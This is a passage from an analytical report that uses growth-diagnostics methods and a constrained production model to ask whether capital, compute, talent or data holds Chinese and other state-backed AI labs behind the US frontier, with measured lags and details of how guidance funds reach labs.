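# Capital, compute, talent or data: which input limits frontier AI in state-backed ecosystems

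## State-backed AI ecosystems and the gap to the frontier

A state-backed AI ecosystem is a national AI industry in which public funds, state-owned investors or state plans supply much of the money or infrastructure. China has the largest. The Gulf states, South Korea, India and several European countries are building their own, often starting with subsidised data centres or a national fund. So far none has overtaken the United States in frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States.

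Building such a model takes capital, compute (computing power, mostly from specialised AI chips), talent and data. Public money can in principle buy more of each, but buying more of an input that isn't scarce changes little. These governments, and foreign governments that want to slow them down, therefore need to know which input holds back the best state-backed models.

### What the four inputs do

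A developer uses its inputs for three activities. The first is training, which sets a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. The model processes huge amounts of text and code, and its parameters are adjusted whenever it predicts badly. Later stages reward it for solving problems. A full run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train its V3 model, and that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, though it marks the second figure as speculative.

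Researchers use smaller runs, called experiments, to try out a design or a data mixture before they commit chips to a full run. Many experiments fail, but the successful ones can be very useful. DeepSeek's "sparse attention", which cuts the computation and memory a model needs, came out of such experiments, and other Chinese labs have since adopted it.

Serving, or inference, means running the finished model for users. Every answer requires computation, so a popular product takes up chips that its maker might prefer to use on the next model.

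Capital is the money that investors, parent companies, banks or governments put up. It pays for compute, talent and data, and labs need it long before the revenue arrives. Zhipu, one of China's leading labs, had only $105 million in revenue in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

AI developers train models, run experiments and serve users largely from the same pool of chips, so a developer short of chips has to choose between a bigger model, more experiments and more users. Compute is also the input that export controls target. These mainly American rules require a licence to sell advanced chips or chipmaking tools to certain countries.

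Talent means the researchers and engineers who decide which experiments are worth running, keep large training runs from crashing, and find ways to make each answer cheaper to serve. Good engineers can make up for some missing chips. Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, argues that Chinese labs work harder on efficiency than their American rivals because they have to compensate for a shortage of chips.

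The first stage of training uses text and code as data. Later stages need scarcer material, such as expert-written examples and problems with checkable answers. Experiments need fresh test questions. Serving a model generates new data, since users show the developer where it fails. A developer can also train on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation.

### Who builds the models in China, and what the state does

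"State-backed" suggests that the state builds the models. In China it mostly does not. The leading developers are private or stock-exchange-listed firms:

- Alibaba, the listed e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. It plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years.
- ByteDance, the privately held company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao models.
- DeepSeek is a private company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund. Few people outside the field knew of it before its R1 model set off a sell-off in American technology stocks in early 2025.
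- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. It has told investors that it plans to list in Hong Kong.
- Zhipu AI, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by mid-July the market valued it at $65 billion.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, listed in Hong Kong in the same month as Zhipu.

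Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier champions against a changing group of dozens of Chinese labs. Gul treats that depth as a strength, and it probably does make China's AI sector more resilient. But it also means that many firms share the country's money and chips, which is a disadvantage if the frontier favors the largest single effort.

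*China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a study by the Berlin-based China institute MERICS, finds that state support is heaviest for chipmaking, which needs enormous factories. Model developers get much less direct state money and benefit mainly from favourable conditions.

The state invests through guidance funds, which are government funds that take equity stakes to steer private capital into chosen industries, and sometimes through state entities that take board seats. This began well before the current boom. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that Chinese governments created an average of 238 new venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018.

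The Chinese state buys AI. In the late 2010s it deployed AI surveillance widely, and Chinese firms came to dominate the world market for facial recognition. The current "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government services.

State-backed research labs train much of China's top AI talent and spin off start-ups. Local governments also give start-ups vouchers that cover 20 to 50 percent of the cost of renting computing power. Shenzhen, the most generous city, caps total voucher funding at 500 million yuan (about $70 million) a year. These subsidies are a real help to small firms but very small compared with the cost of a frontier model.

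The Chinese government's regulation can help or hurt domestic developers. Censorship and licensing rules keep the main Western chatbots out of the Chinese market, leaving it largely to domestic companies. But between 2020 and 2022 the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, stopped the stock-market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group and put technology companies through a long series of investigations. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, proposed that developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. After scholars and companies objected, the July version softened the rules. Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen control when they feel technologically behind and tighten it when they feel strong. If they are right, political risk is part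 of the cost of capital in China, and a tally of state spending does not include it.

### Leading, following and spreading

Whether an input is scarce depends on the goal, and people in these ecosystems pursue at least three: building a better model than anyone else's, matching what the leaders had some months before, and spreading AI, new or old, through the economy.

There is little reason to expect the same input to limit leading in AI, following the leaders and spreading the technology. A leader has to find methods that nobody has tried, which takes many experiments, and then pay for the largest training runs. A follower already knows that a capability is achievable and often roughly how. It can read published papers, study downloadable models and distil rivals' models, so it needs fewer failed experiments per success. Spreading AI may instead be limited by a shortage of cheap serving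 or of firms that know how to use a model, and a country could do it well without training its own frontier model.

Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care most about the third goal, the spread of AI. National plans since 2017 have aimed to integrate AI into industry and public services, with particular interest in robots, vehicles and other physical products. They do not target artificial general intelligence, the human-level or better system that American labs say they are building. China is doing well on the third goal. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent.

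If China is behind because its government prefers factories to frontier models, then the lag is partly a choice, and a search for the constraint behind it will find a spurious one. The best reply is that the government does not train the models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which do, talk about reaching artificial general intelligence, and Chan himself says that export controls and limited capital constrain Chinese labs by limiting their compute. So the companies do not seem to want the lag. The rest of this report is mainly about the companies' two goals, leading and following.

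### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The best Chinese models of 2026 have trailed the best publicly released American models by roughly four to eight months on broad test suites. Popular leaderboards show a smaller gap, and a Chinese model has come first on a few of them.

The longest consistent series is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months. Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. This is only a proxy for China's lag, but a decent one, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

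CAISI estimates model ability with item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In CAISI (2026), its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, that model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. This gap means that on a task DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 succeeds more than nine times in ten.

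Both organisations' scores make it possible to match a Chinese model with an American model that performs about equally well and count the months between their release dates.

| Chinese model | Comparable American model | Lag | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, March and April 2025 | about 8 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | about 8 months | CAISI |
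| GLM-5.2, June 2026, all domains | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026, cyber only | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months | CAISI |

Single rows are uncertain. The confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 is about six points wide, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so six points is about five months of progress. The drop from eight months to six may be real, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

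Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 9 percent in May 2026 and a "record-low" 6 percent in June, after a year in which it averaged 10 to 15 percent, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3 percent, again the lowest on record, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. Stanford and Bloomberg must be measuring the gap differently, since Bloomberg's record low in June was more than twice Stanford's April figure. Bloomberg's own series shows the gap narrowing. None of these percentages can be converted into a lag in months.

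The sharpest dispute is over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by having people compare their answers. K3 also passed Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* estimated the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. It cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up and that the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap no longer held.

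Other evidence suggests that Moonshot's Kimi K3 still trailed the US frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted Kimi K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, but ahead of Fable 5 on only 12. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, noted that the model's preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If that score holds, Kimi K3 continued Chinese labs' earlier rate of progress.

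*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, reports the harshest results. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Another test asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never gained full control over what code the target runs, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. These results cover only cyber, and the institutes' overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 has a wide margin of error because it depends on that single 41-task benchmark. They are good evidence that Kimi K3 has not caught up, but only weak support for any particular estimate of the gap in months.

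Expert estimates mostly fall inside the measured range. In April Chan put the lag at "several months or more". Before Kimi K3, according to Axios, American officials and executives had been reassured by estimates of six to 12 months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published on November 27, gives the latest figure, a possible lag of up to nine months, which it attributes to export controls, still-maturing Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Even a nine-month lag would put Chinese labs only about a month further behind than CAISI found DeepSeek to be in the spring.

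The persistence of the lag matters more than its exact size for identifying what limits Chinese labs. American firms have far more money and chips, and *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the open-models newsletter Interconnects, describes it as odd that they still "can't seem to pull away". Whatever limits Chinese labs has kept them behind the frontier for years without steadily widening the gap.

### Why the measures disagree

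Much of the disagreement over the gap is between results on public tests and results on tests the developer has not seen. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old. On CAISI's suite, which included non-public tests, it matched one about eight months old. CAISI chose its suite before it had results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so cherry-picking and a faulty set-up are unlikely explanations for the difference. On three mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100, which left almost no room for a gap to show. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

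Zhipu's GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Zhipu placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Developers everywhere tune their models towards well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data. Distillation may add to the discrepancy if it transfers a rival's performance on familiar tasks better than its underlying skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak cyber results.

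Gaps measured in months and in index points don't always match. Epoch's four-month lag for open-weight models corresponds to an average gap of eight index points, which the frontier would take about seven months to gain at its long-run rate of 14 points a year. The frontier probably moved faster than that in early 2026, or moved in jumps, so a follower could be four months late and still well behind on score. When the leaders speed up, a lag that stays constant in months grows in points. But a gap in percent can shrink just because both sides are approaching the top of an old test.

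Release dates are also a poor guide to when a lab first had a capability. Nearly all estimates of the lag in months compare release dates, but a developer may spend months testing a model between training and release. Some American labs have clearly waited before releasing models, and if American labs wait longer than Chinese ones, the published lag understates the real one.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a frontier model withheld from general release. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, because of its skill at building cyberattacks. CAISI scored it at 57 percent on the browser-flaw benchmark, against 41 for GPT-5.5, 38 for Opus 4.8 and 21 for GLM-5.2. A comparison limited to publicly available models would have missed the strongest one. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*,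 by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reported that Zhipu's next model could also build complete attacks on its own. The paper dated the gap from the April announcement, which makes it about five months. The true gap is longer by an unknown amount, because Anthropic had the model before announcing it.

The comparisons may also leave out the best Chinese models, which would make the lag look longer than it is. MERICS observed in 2025 that many Chinese companies publish slightly older models and keep their best commercial ones closed, and anyone can download the two Chinese models in CAISI's overall comparisons. But the restricted American models are probably the larger omission, so the estimate of four to eight months is more likely to be too low than too high.

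## How to tell which input is binding

Development economists face a similar question. A poor country usually lacks good roads, schools, credit and courts, and its government has the money and political support to fix only some of them. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) suggested starting with the binding constraint, the shortage whose removal would raise growth most.

They define a binding constraint mathematically. They treat each distortion in an economy, such as a tax or a market failure, as a constraint on a planner who wants to raise welfare. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much welfare would rise if the distortion shrank a little. The binding constraint is the one with the largest multiplier, and it need not be the largest distortion. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily and still gain almost nothing from scrapping the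 tax, because its firms have few projects worth borrowing for. Similarly, a strict export control on chips doesn't prove that chips are what a country's AI labs lack most.

Their comparison of Brazil and El Salvador around 2000 shows how the method works. The two countries looked alike in quantities, since both saved little, invested little and had poorly schooled workforces, but prices pointed to different constraints. Brazil borrowed abroad to its limit and at one point paid a real overnight interest rate of over 30 percent, so savings were clearly scarce. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks had so much spare cash that they lent it to firms in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad began sending much more money home, investment didn't rise. El Salvador invested little because it had few profitable investments to make, so more savings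 would not have helped.

When an AI industry has little capital, investors may have no money to spare, or they may have plenty but see no way to turn it into a good model, for instance because nobody will sell them the chips.

### The four tests

Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, set out how to carry out such a diagnosis. Their four tests can go by the names price, response, workaround and survivors:

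- Price: a binding input has a high shadow price, meaning that one more unit would be worth a lot to its user, whatever the official price.
- Response: output moves when the supply of the input moves. Brazil grew when foreign lenders were generous and slowed when they pulled back.
- Workaround: users spend money or take risks to get round the shortage.
- Survivors: those who need little of the input do best. MCC's *Constraints Analysis*, a guide from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency, explains this with camels and hippos. Where there is no water, camels thrive and hippos don't.

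Each test has a counterpart that an outsider could observe in an AI industry.

| Test | Chips | Money | Researchers | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Labs pay well above the official price | Founders give up large stakes for small sums | Labs bid up pay for the same few people | Labs pay heavily for expert-written examples |
| Response | Models improve after a large delivery or stall after a ban | Models improve after a big funding round | A lab falls back when key people leave | Models improve in a field soon after new data arrive |
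| Workaround | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, training on weaker chips | Early stock-market listings, reliance on a parent company | Hiring abroad, opening foreign offices | Distillation, machine-written training text |
| Survivors | Small or specialised models do well while large ones stall | Labs with rich parents pull ahead of equally skilled start-ups | Firms that copy published methods keep pace with inventors | Firms with many users of their own pull ahead |

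Many of these signs have more than one explanation. *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) describes the logic of diagnosis as Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior belief that an input is binding and updates it on each sign, which counts only to the extent that it is more likely when the input binds than when it doesn't. Distillation is a weak sign. A lab short of data or chips has a reason to train on a stronger model's outputs, but a well-supplied lab might do it too because it is cheap. Chip smuggling is a stronger sign, since few companies would take the legal risk for chips they could buy openly or do without.

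In AI, the hardest evidence to interpret is which developers survive a shortage. Developers who need few chips also need little money, because chips are a large part of what the money buys. If small, cheap models flourish in a country while large ones stall, the cause could be a shortage of either chips or money.

MCC treats an input as binding only if its supply is low and demand for it is strong, and it looks for clear, consistent evidence from its tests. Even then, it usually finds two or three binding constraints for a country. Santos and Hani point out in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that skills bind only when they are scarcer than the other inputs firms need alongside them. So an analyst who finds that chips are scarce still has to compare them with the other inputs.

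Lippolis collects several published objections to the method. The economists Aghion and Durlauf note that it cannot handle a case where an input lacks both supply and demand. Rodríguez asks why a government should remove one constraint entirely when it could halve two. The most serious objection for AI is that the method probably works better for starting growth in a stagnant economy than for improving a fast-growing one. In a fast-growing economy, the constraints that appear later may matter more, and the method cannot predict them.

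### A lab with a budget and a ration

Suppose a lab turns chips K, researchers L and data D into output Y(K, L, D), which could stand for the capability of its next model. A chip costs p, a researcher w and a unit of data d, and the lab has M to spend, so pK + wL + dD ≤ M. An export control limits the lab to K̄ chips however much money it has, so K ≤ K̄.

To find the lab's best plan, attach a multiplier to each limit, λ to the budget and μ to the ration, and maximise

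Y(K, L, D) + λ(M − pK − wL − dD) + μ(K̄ − K).

At the best plan the derivative with respect to each input is zero, which gives

Y_K = λp + μ, Y_L = λw, Y_D = λd.

Here Y_K is the extra output from one more chip, and Y_L and Y_D are the same for researchers and data. The multiplier λ is the extra output from one more dollar, so it measures the shortage of money. The multiplier μ measures the shortage of chips. It is the extra output from permission to buy one more chip, minus what the lab could have got by spending the chip's price on something else. If the lab would not use its whole chip ration, μ is zero and the lab buys chips like any other input.

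Capital is the budget for chips, researchers and data rather than a fourth input, so "capital or compute?" is a slightly misleading question. A lab may have few chips because it can't pay for them, or because it can't get them despite having cash, as might be true of DeepSeek with its hedge-fund origins. Money is the binding constraint in the first case and chip supply in the second, but a chip count alone can't distinguish them.

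Dividing Y_K by λ gives the dollar value to the lab of one more chip, p + μ/λ. The term μ/λ is the largest premium over the official price that the lab would pay a smuggler or a foreign data centre, which is the exact form of the price test. This premium depends on the lab's shortage of chips (μ) relative to its shortage of money (λ). Under the same ration, a rich lab (low λ) would pay a large premium and a poor lab (high λ) a small one. A modest grey-market price therefore does not show that chips are plentiful, because the buyers may be poor.

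The model leaves out at least two things that matter in practice. Rations leak, so chips beyond K̄ are better treated as increasingly expensive and risky than as unavailable. M is also not fixed. Investors who expect the ration to last may decide that a lab is a bad bet and put in less, so a shortage of chips can cause a shortage of money. El Salvador's investment was similarly low because investors expected poor returns.

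### How far researchers can replace chips

The damage a chip ration does to a lab depends on how easily the lab can use researchers in place of chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a cost-minimising lab raises its ratio of chips to researchers when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to chips. When the elasticity is below 1, the lab mostly needs the two inputs together, and when it is above 1, the lab can mostly replace one with the other.

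A standard formula, the constant-elasticity (CES) production function, shows how much this matters. With data left aside and equal weights on chips and researchers, it is

Y = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s and s is the elasticity.

Suppose a lab has one unit of researchers and 0.1 unit of chips, while a leading lab has one unit of each and produces an output of 1. A tenfold difference in chips is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

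At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(½/K + ½/L). The lab's output is 1/(5 + 0.5), or 0.18. Doubling its chips raises output by about 83 percent, to 1/(2.5 + 0.5), or 0.33. Doubling its researchers raises output by about 5 percent, to 1/(5 + 0.25), or 0.19.

At an elasticity of 2, r is ½ and Y = (½√K + ½√L)², so the same lab produces 0.43. Doubling its chips now adds about 21 percent to output, while doubling its researchers adds about 73 percent.

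Suppose that in the example a unit of chips and a unit of researchers each cost 1, so the lab spends 1.1 in total, and that only the ration limits it to 0.1 unit of chips.

| Change | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the chips | +83% | +21% |
| Twice the researchers | +5% | +73% |
| Twice the budget, same ration | +5% | +80% |
| No ration, same budget | about +200% | +27% |
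| Most the lab would pay for one more unit of chips | 100 times the official price | 3 times the official price |

The ration hurts the lab in both columns, because in both it would pay more than the official price for another chip. But chips are the binding constraint only at an elasticity of 0.5, where more money or researchers would add almost nothing. At an elasticity of 2, doubling the lab's budget would help it about three times as much as abolishing the ration. Two analysts could therefore agree on the number of chips, the number of researchers and the strictness of the export controls, and still disagree about what limits the lab because they assume different elasticities. I suspect this explains much of the dispute between those who name chips and those who name money.

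At an elasticity of 2, the lab could match one with ten times its chips by employing 2.8 times as many researchers. At 0.5 it could never match it, since even unlimited researchers would raise its output to only a fifth of the other lab's. Elasticities just below 1 limit substitution less severely. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. At that elasticity, the lab with fewer chips would need about 80 times as many researchers to catch up. No lab can hire that many, although AI systems that do research might eventually change this.

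### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first empirical estimate for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They asked whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress without more chips, but their estimate also bears on whether a country short of chips can compensate with talent.

The dataset has 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from the company database PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI's estimates, and the price of compute from rental rates for AI chips. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports.

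Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and the elasticity measures how far the labs shifted towards compute in response. Whitfill and Wu estimate it as the slope from regressing the logarithm of research compute per employee on the logarithm of the wage divided by the price of compute. This raw-compute version gives 2.58, which would make researchers and compute easy substitutes.

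Another version of the estimate counts experiments instead of compute. As the best models grow, experiments must grow too if they are to show what will work at full size. This version therefore defines the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run as E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute), where x is larger when small experiments better predict the results of big ones. It gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing.

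Both versions describe the same history. The price of a unit of compute fell relative to researchers' wages, and labs bought so much more compute that its share of their spending rose. Buyers behave this way when they can easily substitute one input for the other. But leading models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Measured by the experiment, labs spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, which is how buyers behave when they can't do without it.

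Two results give some reason to prefer the frontier-experiments version. Whitfill and Wu note that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate, but the estimate changes greatly. The raw-compute estimate is also less stable. It drops to 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.67, when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but 0.89 is below 1 and their main raw-compute estimate is above it. The frontier-experiments estimates stay between −0.77 and 0.13.

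That stability is less reassuring than it looks because the frontier-experiments version depends on research compute data that Whitfill and Wu did not have. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. If labs ran fewer of them as each one became more expensive, the true elasticity is higher than the estimate. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be badly wrong. The ratio also seems inconsistent with Epoch AI's finding that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, although the two sources may separate research from training differently.

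The definition of E implies that a follower can get more experiments from the same chips by becoming better at predicting from small experiments, or by aiming at a smaller model than the leaders do. Either would ease a chip shortage, but neither seems to have ended it, since Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can copy published methods.

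Later work has mostly borrowed or assumed the number. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, list the split of research spending between people, data, experiments and running models as one of the biggest unknowns, and ask AI companies to publish it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity below 1 between tasks in AI research. It cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiments are a bottleneck, but leaves that bottleneck out of its model. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes that labs give some teams more chips than others at random, to measure directly how much the extra chips help. Until a lab publishes such a result, the evidence weakly suggests that neither researchers nor chips can easily replace the other at the frontier,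 and the diagnosis has to rely mostly on the four tests.

### How a diagnosis goes wrong

The people who know best what a lab lacks often have a stake in the answer. A Chinese executive who blames chips has an excuse for a weak model and an argument for subsidies. A chipmaker that wants to sell to China gains if officials believe export controls don't work, while an American lab that competes with Chinese ones gains if officials believe they do. MCC has the same problem with business opinion surveys, which it uses as indirect evidence while allowing for bias.

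Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, an awkward admission for a company that sells Chinese models. But that is evidence about the size of the gap and not much evidence about its cause. How labs spend their own money is usually better evidence than either kind of statement, because a lab that pays double for a chip it doesn't need loses money.

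An analyst can easily mistake announced funding for M, the money a lab can spend in the current period. Alibaba's three-year, $53 billion plan comes to about $18 billion a year, and the company may spend much of that on serving its cloud customers. The announced size of a government fund can be even further from any lab's budget, because the fund may not have raised all the money or may invest it in chip factories. Counting these sums as M makes money look plentiful and leads the analyst to blame chips for limits caused by a lack of money.

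Chip counts are misleading when they ignore quality. A hundred thousand chips, each with a quarter of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, have the same total computing power as 25,000 H100s. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, which in this case would be 25,000. This measure still omits memory, the speed of the connections between chips and the quality of the software, all of which matter for large training runs. A country may have many chips but few H100-equivalents, and its labs may be able to use even fewer of those for one large run. Prices need the same care, as the fall in Whitfill and Wu's estimate from 2.58 to 0.89 illustrates.

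Finally, a correct diagnosis can become outdated. Hausmann and colleagues describe how the Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Growth had made its weak institutions matter much more than they did when the economy was stagnant. Something similar would happen to the lab in the CES example. At an elasticity of 0.5 and a budget of 1.1, loosening the ration from 0.1 to 0.55 units of chips triples its output. Beyond 0.55, the lab would not buy more chips even if allowed, because it needs the rest of its money for researchers, so only more money helps. An observer who arrived at that point would find a lab short of money with unused permission to buy chips, and could easily conclude that the ration had never mattered.

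## Capital: how state and private money reaches AI developers

Government grants make up little of a Chinese lab's budget. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent pay for AI mostly out of profits from their older businesses. Start-ups such as Moonshot rely on venture investment until they can list on a stock exchange. State money enters mostly through venture funds and passes through several intermediaries before it reaches developers.

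### From a national fund to a company

In a venture fund, limited partners supply the money and, in theory, leave investment decisions to the general partner, who manages the fund for a fee and a share of the profits. A Chinese guidance fund is usually a partnership run by a government agency, and it mostly acts as a limited partner in other funds. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, found that 73 percent of the money in guidance funds went into intermediate funds first. They had to trace it through four layers to link more than 90 percent of it to companies that make products or provide services.

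The national venture capital guidance fund, which China launched in 2025, is a good example. Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, describes its route:

1. The state planning agency and the finance ministry set up the national fund, with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion).
2. The national fund puts money into three regional funds, one for the area around Beijing, one for the Yangtze delta around Shanghai and one for the area around Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Each has registered capital of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan.
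3. The regional funds put money into sub-funds, which private venture firms typically run.
4. The sub-funds buy shares in start-ups.

Each tier is supposed to attract outside money. The government hopes that the 100 billion yuan will eventually draw a trillion yuan of regional and private capital into its priority sectors.

Sources differ on how much of a typical guidance fund the government itself contributes. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, puts it at 20 to 30 percent of the target size, while Beraja and colleagues describe the government as the majority contributor. The difference may matter less than it seems, because Luong says the "private" investors who provide the rest are often state-owned companies and state-run banks.

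### How a 20-year horizon shrinks

National guidance funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years. That would suit an AI lab, which may need to pay for several generations of models before it makes a profit. But people further down the funding chain have shorter deadlines, according to Wang's interviews with Chinese investors, start-up employees and former staff of state-owned companies.

Local officials change posts every three to five years, and their promotion depends on what they can show by then, so they prefer projects with quick, visible results in their own city. Many attach a reinvestment condition to their funding, which requires the company to invest some of the money locally. For a lab, this could mean opening an office or renting a data centre in a city where it has no other reason to operate.

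Officials also fear losses because a failed investment counts as a loss of state capital and can look like evidence of corruption, according to *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away*, a 2024 study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy. State investors therefore tend to treat shares like loans. In June 2024 the central government promised to stop judging funds mainly on whether they preserve state capital, but Rhodium Group doubted that local officials would take more risks while anti-corruption investigators could still pursue them.

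Redemption clauses make shares somewhat like loans by letting investors sell their stake back to the company, with interest, if it misses a listing deadline or a target for revenue or valuation. Wang reports that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain such a clause, and that the founder is personally liable in about two-thirds of cases. Courts can put founders who don't pay on a national debtor blacklist. Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court gives investors six months after a missed target to demand redemption, which pushes each investor to act before the others do.

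If a lab raises 1 billion yuan, spends it on chips and training, and misses its listing deadline five years later, it must repay its investors when it is least able to. At 8 percent simple interest, it owes them 1.4 billion yuan. This risk gives founders a reason to prefer a modest product that sells soon over an expensive model that might fail. The strongest labs probably get easier terms because investors compete for them, but redemption clauses are common enough to shape what most start-ups attempt.

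| Level | Horizon |
|---|---|
| National guidance fund | 15 to 20 years |
| Sub-fund | 10 years in a recent Shenzhen example |
| Local official | 3 to 5 years in the post |
| Investor's demand on the company | often 3 to 5 years |
| Median time for an AI company to reach a listing or sale, 2025 | nearly 10 years |

The last figure comes from *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), an analysis by the data company PitchBook. The median was five to six years in the late 2010s, so companies now need longer to reach an exit, while their investors want to exit as quickly as before. Even Zhipu, one of the most successful start-ups, took more than six years from founding to listing.

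### What the headline sums contain

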